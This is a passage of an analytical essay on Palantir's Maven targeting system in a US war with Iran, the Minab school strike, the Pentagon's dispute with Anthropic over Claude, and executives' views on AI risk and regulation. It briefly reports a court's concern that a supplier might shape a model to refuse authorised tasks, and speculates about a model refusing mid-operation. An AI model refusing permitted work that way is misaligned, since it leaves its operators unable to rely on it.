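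In June 2025 the Army commissioned Sankar and three other technology executives, including Meta's chief technology officer, as lieutenant colonels in the Reserve. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army part-time on technology. Critics saw a conflict of interest in taking advice from a man whose company sells the Army software. The Army replied that the four would not work on projects involving their employers or share information with those companies. This rule should stop Sankar from steering a particular contract to Palantir, but it does less to stop him from helping the company through general advice, such as persuading generals to buy more commercial software.

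### What Maven does in a strike

The war with Iran was the first large test of Maven. Sankar predicted in a Bloomberg TV interview that people would remember the war as the first large-scale combat operation "really driven" by AI (quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?*, 2026). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, roughly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Maven went on to support almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

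In the war on Iran, Maven did more than the image recognition it began with. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Maven combined intelligence into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike a given target, and drew up options for the attack, including the direction of approach and the munitions. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says staff do this by clicking and dragging in one program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

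On "Face the Nation", Sankar called targeting a process. Stan (2026) quotes him in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* as saying, "People jump immediately to something like AI picking the targets. That's not what's happening." Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours.

Sankar did not calculate the labour per strike, so the following figures are the writer's own. Fifty people working ten eight-hour days put in 4,000 hours, or four hours for each of 1,000 strikes. One person planning 1,000 strikes in four hours spends 14.4 seconds on each, which reduces the labour by a factor of 1,000.

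This is ten times the saving he claimed in 2024, when he told Defense One that Maven let 20 people do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq. He took that comparison from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The earlier claim counts staff, while the newer one counts hours of planning, and the software has also improved since then. However, the earlier figure came from outside researchers, and Sankar gave no evidence for the newer one.

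The four hours cannot cover everything an army should do before it attacks. Analysts have to establish what a building is and who uses it. Planners have to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, which msukhareva, who writes the newsletter AI Realist, describes as tedious and time-consuming. A military lawyer may then have to review the strike before a commander approves it. Even ten minutes of legal review for each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours. Sankar is presumably counting only the work of matching targets to aircraft and munitions, so 14.4 seconds per target is not the time spent deciding whether to kill people. An army can also do much of the checking months before a war. But if planning no longer takes two weeks, the checks become the slowest step, and commanders in a hurry will be tempted to shorten them. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence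 think tank RUSI, likewise describes the pace at which armies are "trading deliberation for speed" as the deeper question.

Whether Sankar is right to deny that AI picks targets depends on what "picking" means. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude, then part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials gave The New York Times (2026) a milder account, saying that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. In both accounts a person can reject a target, but how effective that check is depends on what the person knows and how long they have to review it.

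### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first morning of the war, an American strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

The Minab school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By the time of the strike it had its own walls and entrances, a playground and sports markings, all visible by satellite. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg in September that some analysts had noticed the changes years earlier, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. The Decoder, drawing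 on the Los Angeles Times, adds that the systems holding the information were not connected. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that the school was on an American target list.

At first most officials blamed people, telling The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Semafor's sources agreed. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points out that American forces made similar errors before Maven planned strikes on this scale. In 2015 they hit a medical facility in Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people, and in 2021 they killed ten civilians there after misidentifying them.

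Bloomberg's report shifted some of the blame back to how staff used the software. Its sources described compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI systems and old intelligence. It also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the same report, also lists staffing cuts and describes a gutted civilian-protection office. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reports.

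Palantir's defence is plausible as far as it goes. If the database listed the site as a "Revolutionary Guards facility", Maven may have worked as its designers intended when it offered the site as a target. The failure in Minab was a record that nobody had corrected, whereas critics of military AI usually cite software that misidentifies objects. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, writes in Military Times that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024. Those figures are old, and they concern whether software can tell a truck from a tank.

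But a slower process would have given people more chances to correct it. Semafor notes that a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target without comparing new satellite pictures with old ones. A reviewer with four hours for each strike might have made that comparison, but one approving hundreds of targets a day from a list that looked already checked probably would not have. The Afghan cases show that slower targeting also fails, so more time might not have saved the school, but they don't show that the time was worthless. Sankar's description of targeting as a process is accurate, and it makes Palantir's position harder to defend, because a company that sells a faster process has some responsibility for how well people can work at that speed.

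The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its inquiry. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, when David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, and that would be consistent with everything Bloomberg reported. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues for a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would benefit Palantir if the company is right about its software.

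### Palantir's turn to civilian protection

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI, this time to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). By November, Palantir was also emphasising civilian protection in its case for military software, as TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported two weeks after the midterm elections. TIME saw this as preparation for a divided Washington.

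The idea has some merit. Software can compare this year's satellite images of every site on a target list with those from five years ago, and flag a new wall or a football pitch. No staff of analysts could do that for thousands of sites before each operation. Such a program might well have saved the children in Minab, if it could stop a strike until someone had looked at the warning.

Evidence that AI has protected civilians is harder to find. On the day of TIME's article, Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of early AI-assisted targeting by American forces in Somalia. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after the military introduced AI, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. The increase alone does not prove much against the software, because President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017,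 the year Project Maven began, but it does not support Palantir's pitch either.

Better evidence would require records of which strikes used AI. Airwars reports in a separate investigation that the US military says it cannot tell whether it used AI in particular strikes, so nobody can compare strikes planned with AI to strikes planned without it. Palantir's software already tracks the sources of its customers' data, so the company is well placed to help the military keep such records.

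## AI risk, regulation and who sets the limits, 2023–2026

When the war with Iran began, Maven ran partly on Anthropic's language model, Claude. The Pentagon had just threatened to blacklist Anthropic for refusing to allow two military uses of Claude. The dispute drew Palantir's leaders into an argument about who may limit military AI, and then into a wider one about whether AI is dangerous enough that its development should be slowed.

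### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic began offering Claude to the Pentagon through Palantir in 2024. It signed its own $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Palantir remained the main channel. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs [large language models]," Karp told Mathews (2026) in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*.

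Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) takes this wording, and the dates that follow, from a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei said he could not agree "in good conscience" (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*).

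Palantir may have helped start the quarrel. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, alleged that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its models in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, and that Palantir had told the Pentagon about the question. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with Palantir, apart from routine technical matters. Karp told Mathews that he had talked to all the parties but would not say what about.

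On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, the Pentagon's label for a supplier it considers unsafe to rely on. Three days later his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors also may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the department's views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic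 disagreed and said it was considering further review. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out. The Washington judges were deciding whether the Pentagon had grounds to see a security risk, not whether Anthropic's two limits were wise.

On 11 October Sankar said on "Face the Nation" that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without affecting operations. Stan reports that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that the people who build applications choose among them.

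### May a supplier set terms?

Karp thinks the Pentagon should have "wide license" to use AI. In a July interview on CNBC, he asked whether the country was really going to "outsource the battlefield" to "the consensus view in Silicon Valley" (Farrell, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview*). He made the same argument in his 2019 essay, and it has some force because Americans can vote out a president but not Amodei. Sankar was milder, saying in March that it was in the "national interest" for AI companies to work with the Pentagon and telling reporters he hoped the two sides could settle the dispute, according to Semafor.

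Anthropic asked for assurances on two uses and was willing to supply Claude for the rest. A company that declines certain work does not decide what an army does if the army can buy the same thing elsewhere. Sankar has supplied the best evidence that the Pentagon could. In March, Gioino expected that losing Claude would force Palantir into a costly rebuild of its platform in the middle of its contracts. If the Pentagon instead replaced Claude within about seven months and noticed no difference, Anthropic never had the power over the battlefield that Karp objected to.

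The harder problem, which Katsas raised, is that the Pentagon can read a contract and refuse to sign it but cannot easily tell what a supplier has trained a model to do. An officer might discover in the middle of an operation that the model refuses a task. This is a good reason for the military to test each version of a model and control when it changes, but a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, because OpenAI, Google and xAI could alter their models too.

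Anthropic also had reason to doubt the phrase "any lawful use". No treaty bans weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and the United States opposed binding rules on them in Geneva. A promise to stay within the law therefore gives little protection against the use of these weapons, the first of the uses Anthropic wanted to exclude.

Karp's position on surveillance is closer to Anthropic's than his language suggests. He told Mathews that the Pentagon had no plans to use these products inside the United States and that its terms concerned only foreigners in war. If so, a ban on mass surveillance of Americans would not have interfered with the Pentagon's plans, though it might still have objected on principle. Karp also said he was "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI. He wants Silicon Valley to form a consortium that decides what it will and will not do,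 and said of the limits, "I think we should self-impose them."

That is a reasonable idea, but it is very hard to reconcile with his 2019 essay, in which he accused technology executives of making policy without a mandate when they turned down government work. In a consortium, the same executives would be making policy together. His remaining disagreement with Anthropic is about foreign wars, where he thinks the enemy's use of AI settles the matter. But the enemy's use of AI does not by itself show that American forces need weapons that kill without human approval, the only use Anthropic had ruled out abroad.

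### Karp on a pause

Karp used to dismiss calls for a pause in AI development. In June 2023 he said that only people with "no products" wanted one, according to the BBC's *Stay ahead in AI race, tech boss urges West*. A longer version of the story on TVC News also quotes him as saying, "It's not like if we slow down, the AI race will stop." OODA Loop's *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous* reports that two years later he told CNBC his "general bias on AI is it is dangerous", but that "either we win or China will win".

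By March 2026 Karp had gone further. gentic.news' *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (2026), a machine-written article dated 13 March, quotes him as saying that without adversaries he would be "very in favor of pausing this technology completely". He made similar remarks in other interviews that week. He told Mathews he would want "very heavy" legal constraints on military AI if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build it. The remark about a pause circulated again in September. Sina Finance's *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (2026) gives a version in which Karp adds that people who call for a pause have lost touch with reality and are in effect asking for the adversary to win.

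He concedes much more here than in his 2023 essay. Yet in early September 2026, at an event with the commerce secretary, he said, "I don't believe in the doom message." He granted that it had "elements of truth" but complained that "a certain company" had frightened people with it every day, and said that being left behind was "probably the biggest danger now", according to IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026).

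Karp rejects the doom message, so his wish to stop the technology completely probably comes more from worry about upheaval than about extinction. On CNBC on 12 March, he talked about educated, often female, Democratic voters losing economic and political power to AI. Rude Vulture's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Predicts AI Will Shift Political Power* reports that he said the only possible justification for such disruption was that adversaries would otherwise build the technology first. That position is coherent, but it gives him little answer to people who fear that AI will escape human control, because winning the race does not help if they are right.

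### Liability and nationalisation

Karp also suspects the labs' motives. On CNBC on 17 September, he said that companies such as Anthropic want the government to cap their liability when their models cause harm or use data absorbed from private companies. He thinks only nationalisation could achieve this. Novak (2026), in *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability*, found the interview bizarre but thought Karp "seemed to make some sense" on this point.

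Companies do like limits on liability, but the theory has several problems. A cap does not require nationalisation. Congress has capped the liability of nuclear power companies since 1957 and left the plants in private hands. A company that says in public that its product might kill people also gives evidence to anyone who later sues it. Finally, the theory does not explain why employees have resigned from AI companies over safety, since they gain nothing from a cap.

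Karp's prediction that the government will take over the labs rests on a separate argument about politics. In March, at a conference held by the venture capital firm a16z, he said an industry that takes away white-collar jobs and refuses to help the military will be nationalised. He expected a "horseshoe effect", in which the left and the right agree on nationalisation and nothing else. Constantin (2026), in *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*, reports that by June Karp was telling CNBC that full nationalisation would be the left's mainstream position within two years, and that Senator Bernie Sanders would regret asking for only half of the AI companies. He said he had spent six months warning AI executives about this.

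Karp may well be right about the politics. But lost jobs could lead to nationalisation even if every lab worked for the Pentagon, so cooperating with the military offers little protection. His own reasoning also points towards state ownership. If the battlefield is too important to depend on a private company's opinions, that applies to Palantir, which runs Maven, as much as to Anthropic, which made Claude.

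Palantir has a commercial interest here because it sells customers a way to choose between labs' models and switch later, so they don't depend on any one lab. Sankar said in October that this choice was driving the company's commercial growth. When CNBC asked Karp in July about Palantir's deal with the chip maker Nvidia, he turned to the price of tokens, the fragments of text that labs charge for when customers use their models. According to Farrell, Karp called these prices a "wealth tax" on business and said that customers were "livid" about paying for tokens "that create no value" while handing over their data. In September he advised governments to control their own data and models.

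The advice is sound because a customer who can switch models is safer from price rises and from a supplier's refusal, as the Pentagon found. But Karp has called the labs greedy, unreliable and hysterical, and Palantir's product becomes more attractive when they look that way. Palantir still needs the labs' models. According to Constantin, Sankar told the technology newsletter Stratechery in November that he did not regret working with Anthropic.

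### Sankar and the "doomsday cult"

Sankar acknowledges the danger of AI much less than Karp does. He blames the fear of it on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Many of its members work on risks from AI. On "Face the Nation" he called the movement a "millenarian doomsday cult" combined with a "messianic complex", and said that most of America's roughly 2,000 AI researchers share its outlook. He had made a similar attack in September, after several researchers resigned over safety. *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that President Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" at about the same time.

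Sankar's explanation is that people in Silicon Valley have a "god-shaped hole", an idea he credits to Pascal, and have filled it with "the machine God of AGI". As evidence he said, without naming anyone, that many AI researchers have taken up smoking to show their colleagues how sure they are that AI will cure cancer. Gruber (2026), in *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking*, hoped the story was true and guessed that the smokers must work at Anthropic. Even if they exist, they are a poor example of a doomsday cult, because people who smoke in the belief that AI will cure cancer expect to live long lives.

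Sankar made a more serious point about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who puts the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 per cent, calling this a theological critique rather than a scientific one. He is right that nobody can measure the probability of something that has never happened, so the figure is a judgement. But governments often have to make judgements about unprecedented events. Sankar himself wants the United States to rebuild its factories in case China invades Taiwan, which it has never done, and he would not accept "theological" as an objection to that.

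Some AI researchers may well hold their fears with religious intensity, but the fears could still be correct. Sankar diagnoses the researchers' psychology, but to rebut their fears he would need to show that people will be able to control systems more capable than themselves, or that nobody will build such systems soon.

### Thiel's Antichrist

Thiel agrees with Sankar about effective altruism, which he says "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". Sankar mocks the fear of AI as religion, but Thiel makes a religious argument against regulating AI. He has made it in lectures on the Antichrist, first in a sold-out series in San Francisco in autumn 2025, then in Paris in January 2026, in Rome in March, and privately in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October. Politico obtained recordings of the Nashville talks, and *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting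 AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) summarises them.

The Antichrist is the great deceiver of Christian prophecy. In Thiel's version, he halts technological progress and promotes a "one world government". Thiel seems to argue that because any country can build dangerous AI, a limit on it works only if every country obeys, and only an authority above all countries could make them obey. In this argument, such an authority could restrict technology and freedom everywhere, leaving nowhere to escape to, and frightened people would welcome it.

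An organisation able to stop any laboratory in the world would need enormous powers of inspection and force, and people who propose one should explain what would keep it from abusing them. But most AI regulation is nothing like this. If Congress required companies to test new models before selling them, it would be doing roughly what it already does with medicines, which has not led to world government. Thiel treats modest rules as steps toward tyranny without showing why one step leads to the next. Tuddenham notes that, according to critics, Thiel's Antichrist looks a lot like the people who want to regulate his businesses.

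Thiel's main target this year has been Pope Leo XIV. In May the pope published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on protecting the human person in the age of AI, and called on world leaders to regulate the technology. In July Thiel said the pope was acting as a "Chinese communist agent". By September he had softened this to "useful idiot". Thiel told Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer, that the Chinese Communist Party would not listen to the pope, but there was a chance that Americans would (Constantin, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China*).

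In Nashville, Thiel said the pope wanted to distract people from the Church's sexual abuse scandals, and that former President Obama had taken up AI because the Democrats had no other ideas. Politicians do pick popular causes, but Thiel's claim about the pope's motives is a guess and has no bearing on whether the encyclical is right.

The Vatican did not answer journalists' requests for comment. Catholic commentators and Italian politicians had already objected to Thiel's ideas when he lectured in Rome. The pope has urged companies to build strong ethical guardrails into their models. Beyond safety, he has warned that growing reliance on AI could change what it means to be human. Thiel's point about China does not address that concern, because if dependence on machines makes people worse, Americans do not benefit from becoming dependent as quickly as the Chinese.

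### Would only Americans obey?

Thiel and Karp both claim that limits on AI would bind only the West. In September 2026 three of the industry's most powerful men took a different view. Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the pace at which their models gain new abilities, so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns an AI lab, publicly backed him. All three men have AI products, and they have an interest in a slowdown, since one that everyone observed would help the leading companies stay ahead. The support of Altman and Musk also makes it harder to attribute fear of AI entirely to effective altruism.

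Amodei asked for a slower pace, which is much less than a halt. Karp himself says the United States has "an enormous advantage of production" in AI. A country with a large lead can give up some of it for safety and still be ahead. How much it can give up depends on the size of the lead and on what the extra time would achieve, practical questions that talk of letting China win leaves out.

Thiel and Karp have a good case against a long pause by the United States alone. The Chinese government has no reason to follow an encyclical, and it declined in Spain to sign even the nonbinding declaration on military AI. If American labs stopped for several years, Chinese labs would probably overtake them. The most capable models would then come from companies that the Communist Party can command, which should also worry people who think AI is dangerous.

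The case does not extend to an agreement that each side could verify. Such an agreement would be difficult, because a government could secretly run an existing model on fairly few chips. Training the most advanced models is harder to hide, because it takes large data centres and, as Karp told his audience in September, "You are gonna need a lot of electricity." Inspectors could look for buildings, chips and power lines, so a treaty might limit the training of new models better than the military use of old ones. Whether China would accept inspections is unknown, and its conduct so far is not encouraging.

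Karp has said that he would accept a complete pause in AI development if there were no adversaries, and heavy legal constraints if the adversaries would not build it. A treaty that China verifiably kept would come close to meeting the second condition, so by his own account Karp ought to want someone to find out whether such a treaty is possible.

Thiel would still object, because in his view a limit on AI would be worse if China obeyed it than if China ignored it. But the Cold War arms treaties, even those with inspections, left both superpowers sovereign. Either could withdraw, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. To support his argument, Thiel would have to explain why an agreement on AI would need to be so much stronger than those treaties.
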